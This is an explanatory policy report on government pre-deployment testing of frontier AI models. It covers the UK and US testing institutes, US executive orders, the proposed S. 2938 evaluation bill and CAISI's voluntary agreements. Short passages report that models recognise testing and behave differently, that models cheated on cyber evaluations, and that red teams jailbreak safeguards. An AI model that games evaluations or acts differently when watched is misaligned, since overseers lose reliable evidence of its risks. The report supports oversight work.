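# Government testing of advanced AI before release: programme design, reports to legislatures and expiry dates

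## What government testing before release is, and the choices in designing it

Several governments now test the most capable AI models before the public can use them. In this practice, called pre-deployment testing, they examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The United Kingdom and the United States do this by agreement with developers. China requires a security assessment before public launch, the European Union has legal power to evaluate models, and members of the US Congress have proposed compulsory schemes.

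The models in question are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. They are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training it on huge quantities of text and other data. The frontier moves every few months, so a law needs a rule for which models count. Some laws use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), some use measured capability, and some use both. Compute is easy to count but is only a proxy for danger. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, relied on it in its first year and acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that this could miss other risky systems.

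### What a tester does with a model

The cheapest test is a set of questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), specialists, most of them with doctorates, score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models beat the expert baseline by up to 60%. The test is fast because another AI model usually marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. But it doesn't closely resemble how people use chatbots, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, so a high score is mainly a reason to test further.

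Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out a job rather than only describe it. The tester gives the model tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and lets it work through many steps without help. In computer security, the usual format is "capture the flag". The tester hides a piece of text in a target computer, and the agent has to break in and find it. Harder versions simulate a long attack from beginning to end. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these, according to the institute's running list, *Updates on AISI's work*. The list also includes a mid-2026 finding that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A failed task therefore shows only that the model failed with the computing power it was given.

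In red-teaming, specialists attack the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, and the red team looks for a "jailbreak", an input that gets past these safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that, of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

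The remaining method, the uplift trial, comes closest to testing what governments want to know, which is whether an untrained person could do more harm with the model than with a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the day with their safety filters off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

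That is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Studies done entirely on computers find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, and the AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The need for hands-on skill in the laboratory probably explains much of the gap. But these studies all predate the models of late 2026, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance now.

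### Why look before release

Publishing a model's weights for download is irreversible. Anyone can copy them, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can then recall every copy or force users to install a fix. Users can also remove the safeguards. If a model stays on the company's own servers, the developer can repair it later, so the argument for testing first rests on the harm the model could do before then. Test results can change a release, as in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

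A company could do all of that itself. The AI Security Institute argues for a government tester because an outside body can check the company's claims without a conflict of interest, and a state body can also draw on national security information. Early access also gives defenders time to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. For that purpose, developers may show certain models to the government before release under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

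A single examination gives limited evidence of a model's safety. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Capability also grows after release, as outsiders build better tools around a model. According to the institute, such tools raised the average success rate on one software benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. In 2024 the institute considered the science too young to certify any system as safe, and said that testers should retest a model after significant updates.

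### From Bletchley to January 2025

Government testing in its present form dates from the week of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement. Under the commitments, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out, governments would only "plan" to invest in testing, and no company took on a legal obligation. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, later known as AISI, at the summit, and the United States announced its own institute, now known as CAISI, the same week. When asked whether binding rules should follow, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied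 that legislation "takes time", according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which did impose an obligation on developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. They had to disclose how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order defined these models by capability, as large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through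 deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Because capability is hard to know before training ends, the order also set a provisional threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

This was a disclosure rule covering tests that companies ran themselves, though people sometimes remember it as a government testing mandate. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal, which followed a pilot survey earlier that year. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models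 and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump called the requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported.

### Ten design choices

Anyone who sets up a testing programme has to settle the following, on purpose or by default.

- The *legal basis* is the law or agreement under which the government acts. Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from 1950 about industrial supply for national defence.
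- The *trigger* is the rule that decides which models must or may undergo testing, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
- The *testing body* is the public organisation that runs or commissions the tests. In Britain this is AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- *Access* is what the testing body receives, from ordinary use of the model up to its weights, code and training data. An uplift trial like that of Hong and colleagues needs a version with the safety filters off.
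- The *review window* is the time the testing body has with the model before release. Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, where an earlier draft had 90.
- The *consequence* is what follows from a bad result. In Britain the developer gets feedback, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) disclaimed any responsibility for the decision to release.
- *Secrecy* determines who may see the methods and results. The British institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.
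- *Funding* is who pays, and how dependably. Order 14110 told the Energy Department to build AI testing tools only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.
- A *reporting duty* is a legal obligation on a public body to report to a legislature. US presidents, for instance, have to tell Congress about certain changes to national emergency orders.
- *Expiry* is whether the programme ends on a set date. Order 14110 had no such date and lasted until another president revoked it.

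A decision on one of these often limits the others. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that a round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that full red-teaming and human trials would take several weeks. A thirty-day review window therefore leaves room for the automated tests and some expert probing, but not for the eight-week laboratory trial. A government that wants that kind of evidence has to gather it on earlier models and extrapolate. Secrecy has a similar effect on the trigger. Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmark to determine which models it covers, and Davis Wright Tremaine observes that officials could then widen or narrow the scope without public notice.

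### Approval, participation and voluntary agreement

Public argument about testing tends to run together three different arrangements.

An approval requirement forbids release until the government agrees. For example, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

A participation requirement obliges the developer to take part in testing. The government learns what the model can do, but a bad result does not by itself block the release. European chemicals law is roughly similar. A manufacturer must register safety data before it sells a substance in quantity, but registration does not certify that the substance is safe.

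Under a voluntary agreement, the developer may decline testing. Euro NCAP's car safety ratings are similarly voluntary. Euro NCAP, a body backed by several governments, crash-tests new models and publishes star ratings. No law requires carmakers to seek these ratings, though European law does require a separate approval.

The boundaries are less firm in practice than on paper. If a developer must take part and may not release the model until testing ends, a long review window works like a temporary ban. Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in effect, because a company that hopes for government contracts may not feel very free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Order 14409 as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing or preclearance, but Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use early access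 to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

### Reports to a legislature, sunset clauses and review clauses

A reporting duty requires a public body to report to the legislature, either once or at set intervals. It is of little use unless the law also specifies what the report must contain. The disclosures under Order 14110 were not reports of this kind, because they went from companies to the Commerce Department. Revoking the order did require a report to Congress, but only because the order had also amended an older emergency order on cyberattacks. On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after the revocation, the president informed the Speaker of the House in a three-sentence letter, which opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The letter did not mention what companies had disclosed or what the government had learned from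 those disclosures.

Legislatures can also write an expiry or review date into the law. A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a set date but leaves it in force. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to evaluate it at regular intervals. Either clause can prompt the same hearings and evidence, but if the legislature then does nothing, only a programme with a sunset clause closes.

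## A mandatory programme on paper: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, a bill to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in its testing before they could release them. The bill has not become law, but other members of Congress have since borrowed from it. The full text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has only five sections, and much of the public argument has been about things it does not contain.

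### Who would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Order 14110 used the same figure, but only provisionally. In the bill it is the only criterion, so whether a system is covered does not depend on how dangerous it is.

The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. That requires a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress can already change a law that way, so the secretary would gain little more than the right to suggest a change. This would protect companies, because officials could not quietly widen the scope, as they might under Order 14409. But it would also make the definition slow to correct. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into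 frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can greatly increase capability without a matching rise in training compute.

The Act's definition of a developer includes both the company that built a covered model and anyone who "substantially modifies" one for use in commerce. A start-up that downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it heavily would have the same duties as OpenAI and face the same minimum fine.

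### Taking part without having to pass

A developer would have to participate in the programme and give the secretary, on request, any materials "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. Nobody would be allowed to deploy a covered model without meeting both requirements. Deploying a model means providing access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights for download.

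The bill requires developers to take part in the programme, but compliance does not depend on how their models perform. It sets no pass mark, has no approval step and gives the department no review window. It directs the programme only to "offer" testing, so the department might never test a particular model. If it did, and found that the model could help someone build a weapon, it would send the developer a formal report on the risks, but the developer could lawfully release the model the next day.

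The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require approval before deployment, but press reports often described it as stronger than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said the bill would bar release until a model met "the bill's required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". The sponsors' announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), also slightly overstates the bill. It presents submitting product information before deployment as a standing requirement, while under the bill developers must submit materials only when the secretary asks for them.

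The secretary's power to request information could still delay a release. The bill does not limit how many requests the secretary may make, or how late, and it sets no deadline for the department to declare itself satisfied. Suppose the department asks for a model's training data on the Friday before a planned Monday release. The amount of data is enormous, and the company may hold some of it under contracts that restrict sharing. Until the company delivers the data, it is out of compliance and cannot lawfully release the model. The department could then ask for something else. The bill also leaves "participate" undefined, so an official could argue that a company has stopped participating if it releases its model halfway through an eight-week trial.

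The main restraint is the word "necessary". A company could sue, arguing that the programme did not need what the secretary had requested, although the case might well last longer than the delay. Reason quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The text does not support that description, because a department that has received everything it asked for has no further ground to object. The description is more plausible as a prediction of how a hostile or very cautious department might behave. A clause that treated a developer as compliant if the department had not replied within, say, 30 days would remove most of the problem.

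### What the programme would do

The bill lists eight activities for the programme, three of which concern the tests themselves. The programme would offer standardised and classified tests of how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". It would attack models with jailbreaks at least as good as those expected in the real world. "To the extent feasible", it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, a term the bill does not explain.

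Under two more activities, the programme would give each participant its formal report and recommend ways to contain the risks it had found. The remaining three amount to policy advice. The department would inform future standards and regulation, and help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control. It would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

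The last of these drew a lot of attention. Reason thought it ominous. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took it as a sign that the sponsors were serious. MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The clause would produce only a proposal, since nothing in the bill lets the government take over a company. The accompanying definition of superintelligence probably matters more. To qualify, an AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches and have the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. But it need only "match or exceed" people across most tasks, which is a lower bar than the word usually implies.

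Some of the listed adverse incidents are easier to test for than others. A laboratory can build tests for weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives the people who design or operate it. The list also includes a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which a test before release could hardly measure because it would emerge only after many people had used a model. The definition of loss of control is too broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions, so a customer-service chatbot that replied in English after its operator had told it to use French would qualify.

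According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that pre-deployment testing "is not enough" and that developers' products also need a system for reporting adverse events. The bill defines adverse incidents at length but does not require anyone to report them.

### A fine that shrinks as revenue grows

Anyone who broke the duty to take part or the deployment ban would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Biometric Update judged the penalty high enough to hurt even the largest companies and deter them from treating it as a cost of doing business.

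That view was reasonable in 2025 but no longer is. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. A year of minimum fines would cost the company 0.45% of that, or about 40 hours of sales. The share would be 0.73% for OpenAI, which had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

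Run-rate figures make a fast-growing company look larger, but Anthropic's booked revenue leads to much the same conclusion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 1,200% more than in the same months of 2025, which implies roughly $2.6 billion for the earlier period. A fine of $1 million a day from January to September adds up to $273 million. That would have been about a tenth of the company's revenue for those months in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue would have grown with the company.

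The small fine also weakens the department's power to delay. If officials stalled a release for 30 days, Anthropic could release the model anyway and risk a fine of at least $30 million, which it earns in a little over three hours. The prospect of a larger fine might still deter the company, because $1 million a day is the minimum and the bill sets no maximum. However, the bill does not specify who would set a higher amount or on what grounds. A large company with shareholders and government customers also has other reasons not to break a federal law openly every day. The same minimum fine could bankrupt a small firm within a week if it had modified someone else's model.

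### The plan for Congress

The bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with evidence, and its reporting duty is unusually detailed. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. The plan must contain:

- a summary and analysis of the test results, covering such things as self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development;
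- recommended standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures;
- proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services;
- strategies for keeping the rules effective as algorithms and systems improve;
- suggested changes to federal oversight or resources, such as a new agency or more money;
- evaluations of whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence, damage competition or civil liberties, or threaten humanity's existence, with options for responding to any imminent danger.

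The secretary must then update the plan with new data and resubmit it to Congress at least once a year while the programme lasts.

Only the first and last items require the department to report what it found. The others call for proposals. The second requires the secretary to recommend licensing requirements, which partly settles in advance whether licensing is needed, a question the tests are supposed to inform. A secretary who concluded from the evidence that licensing was unnecessary would have to recommend requirements anyway or fail to comply with the law. A later House bill on nuclear risks handles this better because it would have the department recommend whether further legislation is warranted.

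Congress also might not learn how well the programme worked. The bill does not require the department to report how many models it tested, how long the tests took, which developers resisted, or whether any of them changed a model because of a test.

### The calendar and the end date

The table shows how the dates would fall if the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The duty to take part, the deployment ban and the fine take effect |
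| 1 April 2027 | Deadline for setting up the programme (90 days) |
| 27 December 2027 | Deadline for the plan (360 days) |
| Late December, 2028 to 2033 | Yearly updates, about six in all |
| 1 January 2034 | The programme ends unless Congress renews it (seven years) |

The schedule is tight at the start. If the department used its full 90 days to set up, it would have nine months to hire staff, negotiate access, test models and write a plan for permanent regulation. The final update could also come late. If the department sent each update on the last permitted day, the sixth would reach Congress five days before the programme closed, so members who wanted to decide on renewal in good time would have to rely on the December 2032 update. Congress could avoid this by requiring the final report a year before the programme ends.

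The sunset clause has a more serious flaw. It ends "the program", which the bill defines as the testing programme inside the department. The duty to take part and the deployment ban are in a different section, which has no end date. On 2 January 2034, the law would still forbid anyone to deploy a covered model without participating in a programme that no longer existed. Read literally, this would ban every new frontier model in the United States, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

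A court would probably refuse to read it that way. It could hold that the duty had lapsed because there was nothing left to join, and that no materials could be "necessary" to a programme that had closed. Still, companies would be relying on a judge's good sense, and an administration that wanted leverage over them could exploit the doubt. The bill also sets no starting date for the duty or the ban, so both would apply from the day of enactment, up to three months before there was a programme to take part in. One sentence ending the whole Act on the same day could fix the first problem, and another delaying the ban until the programme opens could fix the second. The sponsors would also need to decide what happens to the code, data and weights that the department had collected by the time the Act ended, because the bill does not address this.

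### What the bill leaves out

The bill's largest omission is funding. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, noted soon after the bill's introduction that it provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for testing out of its existing budget. Part of that budget may be hard to use for testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has much of the expertise that testers would need, but the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year restricts its use of its own funds for AI research, according to a summary in the legislative database AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Others may use NNSA facilities for national security AI work if they cover the full cost, and the rest of the department is free to run such programmes. An earlier bill, which included AI risk evaluation as part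 of much broader research, would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*.

The bill allows third parties to assess models, but it doesn't provide for an outside audit of the programme itself, by the department's inspector general or anyone else. It also doesn't divide the yearly plan into a public report and a classified annex. Much of the testing would be classified, so the department could classify most of the plan as well. The bill doesn't require the department to publish anything, although Blumenthal promised that the programme would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises".

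Companies have the opposite worry, and Coyle objects that the bill does not stop the department from sharing what it collects or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified material, so a newspaper could not get a model's weights just by requesting them. Coyle also objects that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounts to "de facto" regulation and would grow into formal regulation. The sponsors might well agree with the second part, since the bill calls for a plan for formal regulation.

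MIRI views the bill favourably but considers it too narrow. It wants developers to disclose information before training begins and before they use a model internally, because a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous inside the company. The bill may already cover slightly more of this than MIRI acknowledges, since a company counts as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run", and the secretary may request materials from any developer at any time. But the ban applies only to release outside the company, and a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that it has no obligations until a run has passed that threshold. MIRI also wants the plan to address superintelligence built abroad, which the bill does not mention.

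### Why the Energy Department

The Energy Department has supercomputers, staff with security clearances and laboratories that have handled nuclear secrets for decades. Supporters have mostly defended the idea of federal testing more than the choice of this department to host it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

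The most detailed criticism of the choice of the Energy Department to run the programme came in April 2026, after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had put the same programme into a much larger draft bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that the programme would duplicate CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which already works with developers and the national laboratories, and that handing over weights would create a new target for foreign spies. It cites 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's systems between 2010 and 2014, the Russian breach of the department's business networks in 2020, and a July 2025 hack of a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

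The security objection is stronger than the objection that the programme would duplicate CAISI's work, since CAISI relies on voluntary agreements that developers can refuse. A second copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft, and the bill sets no security standard for holding it. But the risk comes more from transferring the weights than from testing the model. Government testers could examine a model on the developer's own computers or through a secure connection, and the bill's wording lets the secretary ask for no more than that. The sponsors could have made such access the rule and required the secretary to justify any request for a copy of the weights.

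### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), from Chemical Facility Security News, suggested this might be enough to get the bill considered. In mid-2026, however, *S. 2938*, on the bill tracker Legisletter, still listed the referral as the latest action.

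Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. They wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, citing recent break-ins by AI agents and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before the election, and that President Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was by then discussing a different measure that would give the commerce secretary powers over developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). By the end of the month, Hawley was promoting another bill of his own to make companies liable for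 harm done by their AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

S. 2938 has no matching bill in the House, according to the tracker LegiPlex. The most similar House bill is H.R. 9965, U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced in July 2026. Like S. 2938, it would place its programme in the Energy Department, with yearly updates and a seven-year life, but the testing would cover only nuclear risks. Representative Jacobs's office's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) describes two further differences. The bill applies to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, which would exempt small firms that modify someone else's model, and it includes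 protections for trade secrets. When Deseret News (2026) asked whether the bill might slow innovation, an aide to Maloy replied that it was research and "not putting guardrails on it".

Both bills will die on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors may reintroduce them, but the bills would get new numbers and have to start the process again, which would at least give the sponsors a chance to repair the sunset clause. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats voting together would need four Republicans to join them, and Hawley is an obvious first candidate. President Trump is the harder obstacle. In September, he said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, and AP's *Beyond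 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. If he vetoed a new version, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

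## The Commerce Department's testing centre and its voluntary agreements

The federal government already tests frontier models without any law like S. 2938, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. No statute created CAISI or defines its job. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. It has tested models under both administrations, but it needs the companies' consent to see a model early and the administration's support to operate at all, and in 2026 that support was less reliable than the companies' consent.

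### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is usually less binding than a contract. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to "major new models" before and after release, joint research on risks, and feedback to the companies in collaboration with the British institute. On 5 May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements then covered five developers, but not Meta.

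The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The fullest public description of their terms is a few lines in a March slide presentation by NIST (2026). CAISI gets "privileged access" to models before and after deployment, and shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service, which lets the testers try jailbreaks that could get an ordinary customer banned. NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

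None of these documents sets a review window, defines a "major" model or specifies a consequence for a bad test result. Under the published terms, a company could submit a model for testing two days before launch, or not submit it at all.

The May announcement is also the primary source for the claim that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure may include tests done after release, because NIST's wording is "more than 40 such evaluations" and the sentence before it also mentions assessments after deployment. Some of the models were still unreleased in May, but NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. If the count starts with the first agreements, it comes to about two a month. That is a respectable pace for a small office, though an overnight run of automated questions and a month of red-teaming may each count as one evaluation.

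NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies made concrete security improvements after CAISI and the British institute tested their systems. CyberScoop reported that the work with OpenAI had revealed two novel vulnerabilities. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The documents probably understate CAISI's work, since it shares its findings in confidence, but both companies had credited CAISI openly the year before.

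### TRAINS, the interagency group

CAISI's staff know how to test a model, but judging whether its answer about a warhead or a nerve agent is dangerous takes other specialists, many of whom need security clearances. In November 2024 the institute therefore founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct red-teaming. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies.

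TRAINS was already eighteen months old in May 2026, when DeepLearning.AI's article presented it as new. Its age lends some support to the objection that S. 2938 would duplicate CAISI's work, since CAISI can already draw on the Energy Department's nuclear expertise.

TRAINS also shares test results within the government. One of its goals is to distribute findings to the national security agencies for use in their own work, according to the March slides. Officials could therefore stop CAISI from publishing results while still letting those agencies receive them.

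### What the public used to receive

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Because anyone could download the model, CAISI needed no agreement with the developer to test it and owed the developer no confidentiality.

CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them by their results. The table gives six of the nine and the overall scores.

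| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
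| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

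p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then puts the capabilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek's model, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

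CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, because its model performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models only two months old. The estimates differ because DeepSeek had not reported the benchmarks in the first three rows of the table, where its model falls far behind the leaders, though it nearly matches them in mathematics and science questions. Two of those three benchmarks use tasks that are not public, so they are hard to train for, which is a good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate. But outsiders can't easily check such tests, and a different weighting of the five fields would give a different lag. DeepSeek's hacking score is also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

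The report also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A hospital or bank choosing between models could use all these findings, and few could have produced them themselves.

### From April to November 2026

By then CAISI had lost one director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Fall while Burns was still onboarding, but according to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

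On 11 May, six days after the new agreements were announced, a Reuters reporter found that the Commerce Department's page about them was gone. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) describes how the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department did not explain the removal. NIST's copy of the announcement remains online, so most of the information is still available.

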